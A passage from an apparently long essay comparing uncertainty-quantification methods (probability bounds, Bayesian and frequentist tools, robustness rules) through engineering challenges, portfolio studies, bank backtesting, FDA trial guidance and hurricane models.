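| A lognormal distribution with uncertain parameters | 0.86 to 1.11 | 1.01 to 4.08 | 0.99 to 4.42 |
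| A lognormal distribution with known parameters | 1.02 to 2.78 | 1.06 to 2.87 | 1.05 to 2.89 |

Ferson and Hajagos gave each source a weight of 25%. The largest average of y then occurs when a is 1 and b is at the top of each source's range. With the nested ranges, this is the mean of 1.80, 1.85, 1.90 and 2.00, or 1.89. De Cooman and Troffaes instead assumed that every source was right. Then b must lie in all four ranges, between 0.6 and 0.8, so the largest average is 1.80.

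The conflicting ranges have no value in common, so De Cooman and Troffaes went back to the widest range, 0 to 1, and their upper limit rose to 2.00. Under equal weights the upper limit fell to 1.73, because some of the conflicting sources give lower values of b. The same change in the evidence moved the two limits in opposite directions because "equally credible" can mean that all the sources are reliable or that each is equally likely to be the one to follow. Kozine and Utkin gave the sources numerical weights, which the problem did not supply.

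When teams reported bounds on the whole distribution of y instead of its average, they agreed much more closely, often to two or three decimal places. Ferson and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to these teams all having averaged the sources with equal weights. Because they had made the same choice about the inputs, it mattered little which theory they used afterwards.

Combining sources can't explain the fourth row of the table, since that problem has only one source for each input. The logarithm of b has a mean μ between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation σ between 0.1 and 0.5. Since b is lognormal, its average is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is exp(1.125), or 3.08, at the top of both ranges. If a is 1, y is 1 + b, so the average of y can be 4.08. Kozine and Utkin's upper limit of 1.11 and Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson's upper limit of 3.7 both exclude this average, which the problem allows.

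Ferson and Hajagos's limit of 4.42 is too high for another reason. A probability box keeps only the outer edges of the permitted lognormal curves, so it also admits curves between those edges that are not lognormal. This raises the largest possible average to about 4.39, and approximations in the calculation could account for the remaining 0.03. The limit of 4.08 is preferable if the shape is certain to be lognormal, but any doubt about that is a reason to prefer the wider limit.

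Ferson and colleagues could not fully explain the differences. They suggest that some teams may have cut off the tails of the distribution, made numerical errors or defined independence differently. When the parameters of the distribution were known exactly, the upper limits in the four papers were much closer, ranging from 2.78 to 3.0, compared with an exact value of 2.87.

In the last exercise, a repeating force shook a weight on a spring, and analysts had to say how many times further the weight moved than it would under a constant force of the same size. Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson used 50 simulated distributions, which suggested that a factor above four was very unlikely, while other teams' bounds allowed a probability of about 10%. With about 1,000 simulated distributions, the results nearly filled the other teams' bounds, so much of the difference was due to the amount of computing.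 John Red-Horse and Allan Benjamin got wider bounds than the other teams, possibly because they ran the calculation separately for each combination of sources and merged the results afterwards, while the others merged the sources first.

### An aircraft, a black box and a wing

Sandia's problems were small enough to check by hand. NASA's Langley Research Center later set a challenge closer to real engineering, using a model of the flight controls of a scaled-down test aircraft, with 21 uncertain parameters such as loss of control effectiveness. Eleven groups from government, industry and universities took part. According to *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016), their answers varied considerably.

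The teams first used measurements to narrow the uncertainty about some of the parameters. They then ranked the parameters by their effect on the aircraft's performance, and each team asked the organisers for better information about four of them. The rankings differed, partly because the teams measured importance differently. Some calculated how much fixing one parameter reduced the uncertainty about the result, while others calculated each parameter's share of the variance. Teams could therefore request information about different parameters and do the rest of the work with different inputs. Crespo calls this a "cascading effect", in which every later result depends on earlier choices.

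The number of random samples also affected the results. To represent variability, teams drew between 100 and 10,000 samples for each set of values of the unknown quantities. If a dangerous combination of conditions arises in 1% of cases, 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing it, while 10,000 will almost certainly include it. Crespo reports that teams with small samples missed a separate cluster of outcomes and so underestimated the aircraft's average result on its worst requirement. Some of the narrowest ranges were therefore wrong. Crespo recommends that teams increase the sample size until the answer stops changing, and says analysts need not apologise for a wide range if it reflects what they know.

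A method that relies on random sampling can give different results each time it is run on the same problem. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (Zhong and Fu, 2026) returns to the first part of the NASA problem. Many Bayesian methods for this task simulate the system for each candidate set of parameters and score how well the results match the data. If the method draws new random samples every time, the same candidate gets a different score each time. In one of the paper's test problems, this noise was about 29% of the score. Zhong and Fu reuse one set of samples for every candidate, which removes the variation between runs, although the answer still depends on which samples they drew. Their complete analysis takes about half a minute on a desktop computer. The Bayesian calibrations in the original challenge took between 5 and 96 hours, though faster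 computers may account for some of the improvement.

In 2014 Sandia set a more open problem, in which teams had to judge how far they could trust a model's predictions. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) reports significant differences between the five responses at every stage. One team worked with bounds on probabilities (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*), while others used Bayesian methods to fit the model to the data. The teams also used the data and the model differently, so the differences between their responses can't be attributed to the choice of uncertainty method alone.

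NASA's 2025 challenge with DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses industrial risks, offers a cleaner comparison because one team tried two methods. The simulated system had two quantities that varied at random, three unknown constants and three settings for the designer to choose. Each team could collect 100 samples at each of ten settings (NASA and DNV, 2025). Manque, Fritsch and colleagues (2025), in *Taking on the NASA and DNV Challenge 2025*, estimated the unknown constants in two ways. Method A searched for the probability distributions that made the simulated results most like the data. Method B started from uniform priors and updated them on one dataset after another.

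| Unknown constant | Best estimate, method A | 95% interval, method A | Best estimate, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.329 | 0.318 to 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Second | 0.631 | 0.618 to 0.642 | 0.608 |
| Third | 0.480 | 0.465 to 0.495 | 0.423 |

Manque and colleagues describe the best estimates as very similar, but two of method B's estimates lie outside method A's intervals. Method B allowed a much wider range of values, so its results are consistent with method A's estimates. Part of the difference may come from the inputs, since each method used three of the four available datasets and kept a different one for checking. The label "Bayesian" wouldn't have helped a reader predict any of this, because the team used it for both methods, and in method A it refers to the search algorithm.

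The team used the wider results from method B for the design stage, to be cautious. In *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025) had asked for the best settings under several definitions of "best", all of which guard against the worst values of the unknown constants. The team answered five such questions and produced three designs.

| What the design has to achieve | Lowest performance | Highest probability of failure |
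|---|---|---|
| The best worst-case performance | 5.67 | 7.4 in 10,000 |
| The lowest worst-case probability of failure | 5.47 | 0.14 in 10,000 |
| The best worst-case performance, with a limit on how severe failures are on average | 5.18 | 5.9 in 10,000 |

The computer search also returned the first design when the probability of failure was limited to 10 in 10,000, and the second when it was limited to 1 in 10,000. Moving from the first design to the second reduces the worst-case performance by about 4% and cuts the highest probability of failure by a factor of more than 50. These three designs come from the same model, data and uncertainty method, so they differ because of the question, and perhaps partly because of the search. The second design's probability of failure is far below the limit of 1 in 10,000, and a finer search would probably have found a design that gave up some of this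 margin for better performance.

Engineering tests are most useful when the organisers can later reveal the right answer. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) did this in its second challenge, which concerned a wing section with a flap. Teams received lift, drag and pitching-moment values, with error ranges, for seven combinations of wing and flap angle, and had to predict the uncertainty for four others.

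Davis and Renganathan (2026), in *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification*, corrected a fast computer model using the seven known points. They treated the true angles as unknown and gave each a probability distribution over its stated range. Between 94.2% and 95.8% of their predicted values lay inside the organisers' 95% intervals. A much higher share would not have been better, because correctly centred predictions would have put nearly 100% inside if they were spread half as widely as the truth, and about 67% if they were spread twice as widely.

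This result is some evidence that putting a distribution on a range isn't always misleading. But it covers three quantities at four conditions on one wing section, and the ranges for the angles were small.

### Five ways to be robust

In water planning, researchers have deliberately varied the definition of success. Many planners want a robust plan but measure robustness in different ways. Suppose two plans for a city's water supply are tested in ten futures, and the planner records the share of months in which the city can meet all demand. Plan X scores 96% in eight futures and 70% in two. Plan Y scores 94% in all ten. If the city requires at least 95%, plan X succeeds in eight futures and plan Y in none. If the city requires 93%, plan Y succeeds in all ten and plan X still in eight. Lowering the requirement by two percentage points reverses the ranking.

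In 2015 Jonathan Herman, Patrick Reed and colleagues compared ways of generating plans, sampling possible futures and measuring robustness for the water supply of the Research Triangle, a fast-growing urban region in North Carolina. Different choices led to substantially different plans. They recommended asking the people affected what minimum performance they need on several measures, then counting the futures in which a plan provides it. This makes the definition of robustness explicit, but the count still depends on which futures the analysts include.

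Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti asked a similar question in 2016 about Lake Como in northern Italy, whose operators have to balance flood protection against water for irrigation. They compared five decision rules for running the lake under a changing climate: maximin, minimax regret, maximax (based only on each policy's best result), Hurwicz's rule (based on a weighted average of the best and worst results) and Laplace's rule (based on treating all the futures as equally likely). The rules led to different policies. An operator who adopts one without thinking about it may therefore run the lake according to an attitude to risk that nobody involved holds.

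Cameron McPhail, Holger Maier and colleagues (2018) explained when such rankings should agree. They broke each measure of robustness into three choices: whether to use a plan's raw performance, its regret or a pass mark; which futures to count; and how to combine the results into one number. Two measures tend to rank plans the same way if they are based on similar choices, or if one plan is better than another in nearly every future. They tend to disagree if each plan is better in some futures, because the ranking then depends on which futures count. Case studies of Adelaide's water supply, Lake Como and flood protection on a hypothetical river supported this explanation.

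Before arguing about definitions, planners can check whether one plan beats another in every future they have tested. If it does, none of the five rules above will rank it lower. In the example of plans X and Y, the city has to decide whether it cares more about avoiding a small shortfall in most futures or a large one in a few.

### Fourteen rules and one simple benchmark

Finance provides a harder test because researchers can use past data to calculate how much money each method would have made. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal published a comparison of 14 rules, some of them Bayesian, for dividing money among investments. They tested the rules on seven sets of monthly returns, and for each month the rules could use only earlier data, typically from the previous ten years. The benchmark was to put the same amount into every investment, which requires no estimates.

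None of the portfolio rules was consistently better than equal weighting. One measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. For American industry sectors, the best fixed portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, while equal weighting had 0.19. The standard optimisation rule, which treats estimated averages, variances and correlations as exact, had only 0.08. A Bayesian rule that pulled the estimated averages towards a common value did little better.

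A simple example shows how estimation errors do so much damage. Suppose two shares both have a true average return of 0.5% a month above the safe rate, a standard deviation of 5% and a correlation of 0.9. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each and has a Sharpe ratio of 0.10. With ten years of data, the standard error of each estimated average is 5/√120, or about 0.46 percentage points. The difference between the two averages has a smaller standard error, about 0.20 points, because the shares are correlated. Estimates of 0.6% and 0.4% would still be quite normal.

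Because the shares are so similar, the optimisation turns this small difference into large, opposing positions. Each share's weight is proportional to its own estimated return minus 0.9 times the other's, which gives 0.24 for the first and −0.14 for the second. Scaled to add up to 100%, the portfolio has 240% of the investor's money in the first share and a 140% bet against the second. Its true Sharpe ratio is 0.08, about a quarter below that of equal weighting. If the estimates were 0.7% and 0.3%, the weights would be 430% and −330% and the Sharpe ratio 0.05. Estimates at least that far apart would arise about one time in 20.

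A Bayesian who moved the estimates of 0.6% and 0.4% halfway towards their average would use 0.55% and 0.45%. The Sharpe ratio would improve to about 0.09, but the weights, 145% and −45%, would still be far from equal. A Bayesian who was certain beforehand that the two averages were equal would hold equal amounts, as the benchmark does. In this example, the strength of the prior matters more than whether the investor uses Bayes' theorem.

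DeMiguel and colleagues estimated how much data the standard rule and its extensions would need to beat equal weighting. They would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, with 25 investments and about 6,000 months with 50. This means that average returns are very hard to estimate from the amount of data investors have, not that estimation is useless in general.

Later researchers have found rules that do better, and much of their disagreement with the original study is about its inputs. In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued that the poor results came from estimating returns over short periods. When they used longer histories, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) blamed the design of the comparison, which they said focused on portfolios with large estimation errors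 and heavy trading. Their own rules, which used fewer estimates and traded less, beat equal weighting even with high trading costs.

Other studies combined methods. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) mixed equal weighting with more sophisticated rules and found that the mixtures usually did better than either part alone. Evan Anderson and Ai-ru Cheng (2016) averaged over many Bayesian models, each based on a different stretch of history, and chose portfolios that also allowed for errors in the models. Their method beat equal weighting on most of 24 datasets.

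These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers already knew that equal weighting was hard to beat and could adjust their rules until the rules succeeded on past data. The original comparison may instead understate how well such rules can do, because it tested them with inputs that DeMiguel and colleagues chose, and an investor might have better ones. Ming Yuan and Zhou later proved that equal weighting becomes optimal as the number of investments grows, whatever the length of the data, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out. An investor who thinks these conditions roughly hold has a good reason to use equal weights, unless they have reliable information about particular investments.

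## How should the expected challenge decide the method?

Modellers who think the task should decide the method first find out who will examine the model and what that person will want to know, then pick a method whose output answers those questions. For example, an investor who puts the same amount into every investment doesn't have to estimate returns, but that rule gives no idea of how much the portfolio might lose next month, which a client or a bank supervisor may ask.

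### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different tools answer different questions.
2. Somebody other than the modeller judges the model.
3. The modeller can usually predict what that judge will ask.
4. So the modeller should use the tool whose output answers the judge's question.

There is good evidence that uncertainty tools answer different questions. After breaking 25 cables, the engineer had a 95% confidence interval of 96.1 to 103.9 kN for the average strength. A customer hanging a load from one cable needs the range for a single cable, which is wider, about 80 to 120 kN, because single cables vary far more than averages. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) call it "construct drift" when someone calculates the uncertainty of one thing and uses it to support a claim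 about another. They think it is widespread in scientific machine learning. They don't rank the statistical schools, but they object to people switching between them without saying so.

How an analyst gets a result also affects which questions the analyst can use it to answer. Patra and Jha argue that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the conduct of the study and the method's guarantee match. Suppose the school district measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a reading app that has no effect. There is a 64% chance that at least one 95% confidence interval will exclude zero. An analyst who reports only that interval can't claim 95% coverage for it.

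The exceptions are tools that reduce to the same calculation, as in the truck example, where a single weight limit answers two questions.

In some industries, the law requires outsiders to judge models. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, a bank can use its own models to calculate capital for market risk only if its supervisor explicitly approves. A firm that builds a model for its own use may have no outside judge. The modeller can then ask whoever would bear the loss if the model is wrong what questions they have about it, though they may not have any yet.

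The premise that judges are predictable is weaker. Many regulators publish their tests, but some haven't decided what to ask, and a single model may have several judges who want different things. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the judge's question is a good one.

### Which tool answers which challenge

| Challenge | Who might ask | Tool whose output answers it | What can spoil the answer |
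|---|---|---|---|
| How often is this wrong? | A bank supervisor or an auditor | A frequentist limit with known coverage, or a backtest of any limit | Too few past cases, or conditions that change |
| What do you believe, given all the evidence? | A customer, or a drug reviewer with earlier trials to consider | A posterior probability | A prior that the challenger rejects |
| Could any allowed input break it? | A safety certifier | Interval arithmetic, a probability box or robust optimisation | An input outside the allowed range |
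| What if this event happens? | A bank supervisor or a city planner | A scenario analysis or stress test | A dangerous event that nobody named |
| What if an opponent exploits it? | A fraud team or an option seller | Maximin or a superhedge | A move that the modeller left off the list |

The answers can conflict. For example, a satellite operator can end up acting differently on the same close approach depending on whether they use the best estimate of how many collisions to expect or a limit on how often they fail to avoid one.

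Arrow objected to maximin because nature has no motive to hurt anyone, but that objection doesn't apply to thieves. In *The Wrong Probability for the Right Problem*, the risk writer pflefler describes fraud rings that make small purchases to learn how a bank's model reacts. Suppose a bank gives each new account a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, for the share of its purchases that are fraudulent. It blocks large purchases until the posterior mean falls below 0.5%. If a thief opens an account and makes 150 honest purchases of $2 each, the posterior mean falls to 1 in 250, or 0.4%, and the bank lets through a fraudulent purchase of $5,000.

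The bank applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but its model assumed that every purchase had the same chance of being fraudulent, and the thief chose the order of the purchases. A frequentist estimate from the same 150 purchases would rest on the same assumption. If the bank instead requires a phone call before any purchase above $300, it limits the loss on an unconfirmed purchase to $300, whatever the thief has learned about the model. The rule also inconveniences honest customers making large purchases. A company that can stop a trial whenever the results look good is a similar opponent.

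### Counting a bank's bad days

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out its test of banks' loss models in the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each trading day the bank states its 99% value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors then count the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded that value, over 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

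The counting rules are slightly unfavourable to the bank. Supervisors count exceptions once using the bank's actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and they use the higher number. A day with missing data also counts as an exception.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each result for accurate and inaccurate models, assuming the days are independent. A model has 98% coverage if losses stay within its limit on 98% of days. The multiplier in the table raises the bank's capital requirement.

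| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Probability if true coverage is 99% | If it is 98% | If it is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 (amber, formerly yellow) | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more (red) | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model therefore has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, while a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The committee uses three zones because any single cut-off would either reject many accurate models or accept many inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, the bank can present more information about its model before the supervisor acts.

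The committee chose the multipliers to make up for the apparent fault. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If results follow a normal distribution, a 99% limit is about 13% higher than a 98% limit, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The committee adds that real losses may have fatter tails, which would call for larger increases.

A Bayesian model is judged by the same count. Suppose a bank's daily results are normal with a mean of zero, and the bank estimates the standard deviation from the previous 250 days. A modeller who treats the estimate as exact sets the limit at 2.326 estimated standard deviations. A Bayesian with a common default prior allows for error in the estimate and sets it at 2.341, and so does a frequentist who allows for the same error. On average, the lower limit produces 2.6 exceptions a year and the higher one 2.5. If the market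 becomes 15% more volatile, both produce more than five. How quickly the model adjusts to the change therefore matters far more than whether the modeller is frequentist or Bayesian.

According to pflefler, frequentist methods suit market risk because data are plentiful and regulators want results that others can reproduce. A statement about a posterior probability that depends on a prior would, in pflefler's words, be "a difficult sentence to put in a Basel III submission". But for the backtest the bank submits a number for each day, and supervisors don't need to know its prior, although the bank does also have to explain the prior to the people who check its model.

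The backtest also doesn't give the probability that the model is accurate. Suppose a supervisor thinks that half of all banks' models are accurate, with 99% coverage, and half have only 98% coverage. A bank then reports four exceptions, which happens 13.4% of the time with 99% coverage and 17.7% of the time with 98%. The bank is in the green zone, but the probability that its model is accurate has fallen from 50% to 43%. For a supervisor who initially put that probability at 90%, it would fall to 87%.

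The test also penalises only limits that are too low. A bank could set its limit at the worst loss that interval arithmetic allows, have no exceptions and stay in the green zone, but it would have to hold much more capital. The test also counts a loss one dollar above the limit the same as a loss of ten times the limit.

The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets looser rules for single trading desks. A desk must stop using the bank's own model to calculate its capital if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose 99% limit really covers only 95% of days will still have 12 or fewer exceptions 52% of the time.

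### Effective challenge and named events

American supervisors ask broader questions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get the model changed.

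The guidance comes close to the argument that the task should decide the method. Good development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose, which helps the developer choose data, methods and tests. The tests may include trying alternative methods and comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The agencies consider the comparison with outcomes particularly useful if the model relies heavily on expert judgement, as a Bayesian model with an informative prior does. They don't tell banks to prefer frequentist or Bayesian methods.

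The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Effective challenge is hard to fit into the table because an expert reviewer can ask any of the five questions. A modeller can't choose one tool in advance that will satisfy such a reviewer, but can record the model's purpose and the alternatives.

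In a stress test, by contrast, the supervisor specifies the event. Suppose a bank holds $430 million of shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Assuming a normal distribution, its one-day 99% loss limit is $10 million. If the supervisor asks what happens when shares fall by 30%, the answer is a loss of $129 million. Under the bank's daily model, a 30% fall in one day is a move of 30 standard deviations, which is practically impossible. Replying that the event is very unlikely would not answer the supervisor's question, even if the model had been in the green zone for ten years.

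A bank may have to answer both kinds of question about the same positions. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the rules, included the backtest and also required stress tests for one kind of trading portfolio.

### Drug trials that use earlier evidence

Drug regulators have traditionally asked how often a useless drug would pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants that rate to be at most 2.5% across all the main and secondary questions in a trial. But the FDA has also had final guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices since 2010. When Lizzie, an ecologist who writes on Gelman's blog, passed on a remark from a meeting of consultants that "No regulatory body uses Bayesian statistics to make decisions," readers replied with counterexamples, including the main trial of Pfizer's Covid vaccine.

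In January 2026 FDA published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated gut infections, which FDA approved in 2022. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally combined that trial's results with those of an earlier, smaller trial.

A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum is high enough. FDA describes several ways to choose the required probability:

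- The company can set it so that a useless drug passes at most 2.5% of the time. FDA thinks this may suit trials with little prior information, or trials in which Bayesian calculations guide changes along the way.
- FDA can read the posterior directly. If the prior is an accurate summary of the earlier evidence, a 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% chance that it doesn't, and FDA decides whether that is small enough.
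- The company can base it on the drug's risks, or on the harm done by approving a useless drug compared with rejecting a good one.

The first two approaches can lead to very different trials. Suppose an earlier trial found a benefit equal to two of the new trial's standard errors, and contained half as much information as the new trial will. The company uses the earlier result as its prior and requires a 97.5% posterior probability of some benefit. The new trial then succeeds if its own estimate is at least 1.40 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.96 without the earlier trial.

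If the drug does nothing, the new trial reaches 1.40 about 8% of the time. To bring this down to 2.5%, the company has to raise the required posterior probability to 99.2%. The estimate then has to be at least 1.96, as it would without the earlier trial. In this simple design, controlling the error rate in the usual way cancels all the benefit of the earlier evidence. If the earlier trial was right and the true effect is two standard errors, that benefit is an increase in the new trial's chance of success from 52% to 73%.

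The FDA accepts that its usual criterion may not be appropriate for trials that borrow information. It points out that frequentists define the false positive rate as the share of useless drugs that pass, while Bayesians define it as the share of passing drugs that are useless. In the example, the frequentist rate is about 8%, but if the prior is right, at most 2.5% of passing drugs are useless or harmful.

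Some Bayesians dislike even the option of controlling the usual error rate. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports the statistician Frank Harrell's argument that decision makers need the probability that the drug works, and that tying it to long-run error rates causes confusion. The post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) said of the same option, "That does not sound encouraging!" But a regulator that doesn't trust a company's prior has a good reason to ask for an error rate that doesn't depend on it.

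Companies that don't use the usual error rate need the FDA's agreement, and they still have to show how the trial would perform. They simulate trials with true effects drawn from a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and report how often the trial reaches the right conclusion. Ji says companies also have to hand over materials including the code, software versions and random-number seeds. With these, a reviewer can reproduce a posterior as exactly as a p-value, which weakens pflefler's contrast between subjective Bayesian methods and reproducible frequentist ones.

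European regulators are further from a decision. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acknowledged in its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (January 2026) that its position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials was unclear. Among other things, it has yet to decide which error rates it could accept for trials that borrow outside data. It plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. A company now designing a trial for both markets can predict fairly well what American regulators will ask, but not what European regulators will.

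### Hurricanes and food

Insurers buy hurricane models from specialist firms, which submit them for approval to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* looks at one leading firm, Risk Management Solutions (RMS). RMS averages 13 models to get its preferred estimate of how often hurricanes will reach land in the coming years. In some of these models, the low hurricane activity of the 1970s and 1980s is part of a natural cycle and may return. In others, volcanic particles caused it by cooling the sea, and these models forecast more hurricanes.

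The Florida commission certified RMS on only one of the 13, which assumes that hurricanes are equally frequent in every period and estimates their frequency from the historical record. An outsider can check such a model against the record more easily than they can check a forecast of the next few years, but an insurer setting next year's prices is more interested in the forecast. RMS therefore has one model for the regulator and another for insurers, as the task-based argument recommends, but an insurer still has to decide which to believe.

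The record is too short to show which model is more accurate. Suppose one model predicts 0.6 major hurricanes a year and another predicts 0.7. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 400 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but at most 120 years are usable. Britain's insurance regulator, which supervises the insurer in the study, wants companies to hold portfolios that would bankrupt them at most once in 200 years. There is a 55% chance that a 120-year record contains no 1-in-200-year event.

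RMS's average gives more weight to models that would have predicted past hurricanes well, but the weights depend on the method used to score the predictions. Australia's weather bureau lists more than 50 methods for evaluating probability forecasts. Companies in the hurricane market use different scoring methods, which can support different results, and they keep those methods secret. Insurers that distrust the average often multiply it by a number above one, but they have no principled way to choose that number.

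*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* recommends using a wider range of probabilities when more is at stake, even if the question is the same. Suppose an insurer has little confidence that the yearly probability of a destructive hurricane is between 1.8% and 2.2%, but high confidence that it is between 1% and 4%. For a small policy, it might use the narrow range and price the risk at 2.2% of the insured sum. For a policy that could bankrupt it, it would use the wide range and charge 4%.

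The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis matches the method to the type of assessment. It separates routine assessments, which follow a standard procedure that already allows for uncertainty, from assessments of new problems. For example, toxicologists usually divide the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100 to cover differences between animals and people and among people. A dose of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight gives a limit of 0.05 mg per kilogram. In a routine assessment, the assessors therefore mainly have to check that nothing about the case is unusual.

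For a new problem, EFSA asks its experts how probable they think the conclusion is, given all the uncertainties they have identified. They may give a range, and EFSA uses a scale on which "likely" means 66% to 90%. Experts who can't give any probability have to say so and describe the uncertainty in words. Officials deciding whether to allow a substance need an overall judgement, so a probability is a sensible answer. Results from frequentist studies are part of the evidence the experts consider.

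### Choosing whatever passes

If the judge's question decides the method, a modeller who wants approval can try several methods and submit the one that passes. Patra and Jha cite evidence of this risk from a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers use Registered Reports for less certain ideas, but selective reporting probably explains much of it.

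Suppose a bank tries five faulty models on last year's data, each with a true coverage of 98%. If their results were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one stayed green. Models tested on the same year usually give similar results, so the real chance would be lower. A drug company could do something similar with its two trials. If it commits in advance to analysing the new trial alone, or to combining both, a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time. If it waits for the results and then picks the better analysis, a useless drug passes almost 4% of the time.

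The usual reply is prespecification, or fixing the method before seeing the data. The FDA expects companies to specify the prior and the success criteria in advance. Banks necessarily prespecify in the backtest, because they state each limit before they know the day's result. A model that passed last year's test by luck has only a 44% chance of staying in the green zone next year.

Prespecification doesn't stop anyone from choosing the easiest test. The company whose earlier trial went well can openly plan to combine the two trials, and its useless drug would then pass 8% of the time. In *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, van de Ven asks how regulators can keep tests equally severe across different approaches. The FDA protects against this mainly by demanding a strong justification for borrowing, including why a trial without it isn't feasible and why the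 earlier evidence is relevant.

Reporting more than one method also helps. Suppose the new trial's estimate is 1.7 standard errors above zero. The posterior probability of benefit is 98.6% with the earlier trial and 95.5% without it, so the drug passes only if the analysis includes the earlier trial. EMA mentions "tipping point" analyses, which look for the prior at which the conclusion changes. Here, the conclusion changes when the earlier trial gets slightly less than half of its full weight. Reviewers can then discuss whether its patients and treatment were similar enough to the new trial's to justify that weight, a medical question they are qualified to answer.

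A bad model can also pass a test. Suppose a bank stated an impossibly high limit on 49 days out of 50 and a limit of zero on the fiftieth. About half of all days bring a loss, so the five zero-limit days each year would produce about 2.5 exceptions, the number expected from an accurate model. But the limits would contain no information about risk. A count of exceptions would not reveal this, but an expert who read the bank's explanations of the exceptions would see it immediately.

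Prespecification and multiple methods work least well for hurricanes. Modellers already know the historical record they test against, so they can't commit to a method before seeing it. A second method is a useful check only if the two can fail separately. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns banks about models that share assumptions, data or methods, because one fault can affect all of them. RMS's 13 models rely on largely the same short record of storms, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among 13 independent estimates.

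## Is a single theory still needed behind the choice of tools?

A company that chooses methods by task might use p-values to test materials, maximin to price contracts and a prior to forecast demand. Lindley objected that methods that look sensible alone may work badly together, and that only one theory makes them fit.

### Two sensible tests that make a bad pair

Suppose a manufacturer tests new alloys, each of which is either no stronger than the old one or stronger by half a standard deviation. Half of its projects can afford to test 9 specimens and half can afford 100. Every project uses a conventional frequentist rule, which approves the alloy if the specimens' average strength is at least 1.645 standard errors above the old alloy's. An alloy that is no stronger than the old one has a 5% chance of approval.

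The company could instead set one threshold for the strength of the evidence and approve an alloy if the data are at least 2.3 times as probable for a stronger alloy as for a useless one.

| Projects | Useless alloys passed, 5% rule | Good alloys missed, 5% rule | Useless alloys passed, common threshold | Good alloys missed, common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 specimens | 5% | 55.8% | 9.6% | 42.2% |
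| 100 specimens | 5% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Average | 5% | 27.9% | 5% | 21.6% |

With the common threshold, the company passes the same share of useless alloys overall as with the 5% rule and misses fewer good ones. The 5% rule does worse because it treats the same evidence differently in different projects. With 9 specimens, an alloy passes only if its data are at least 3.8 times as probable for a stronger alloy as for a useless one. With 100, some alloys pass even though their data are 72 times as probable for a useless alloy as for a stronger one.

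Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, generalised this. To be sure that no other set of tests does better on both kinds of error, the company has to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the same weights in every project. The weights work like prior probabilities multiplied by the loss from each mistake, so the company behaves like a Bayesian. The argument also counts against choosing a minimax test separately for each sample size.

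This is the strongest argument against choosing by task, but it depends on someone caring about the average over all projects. For a customer who buys only from the small projects, the chance that a useless alloy is approved would rise from 5% to 9.6%, and the improvement in the large projects would not help.

### Lindley's case for probability

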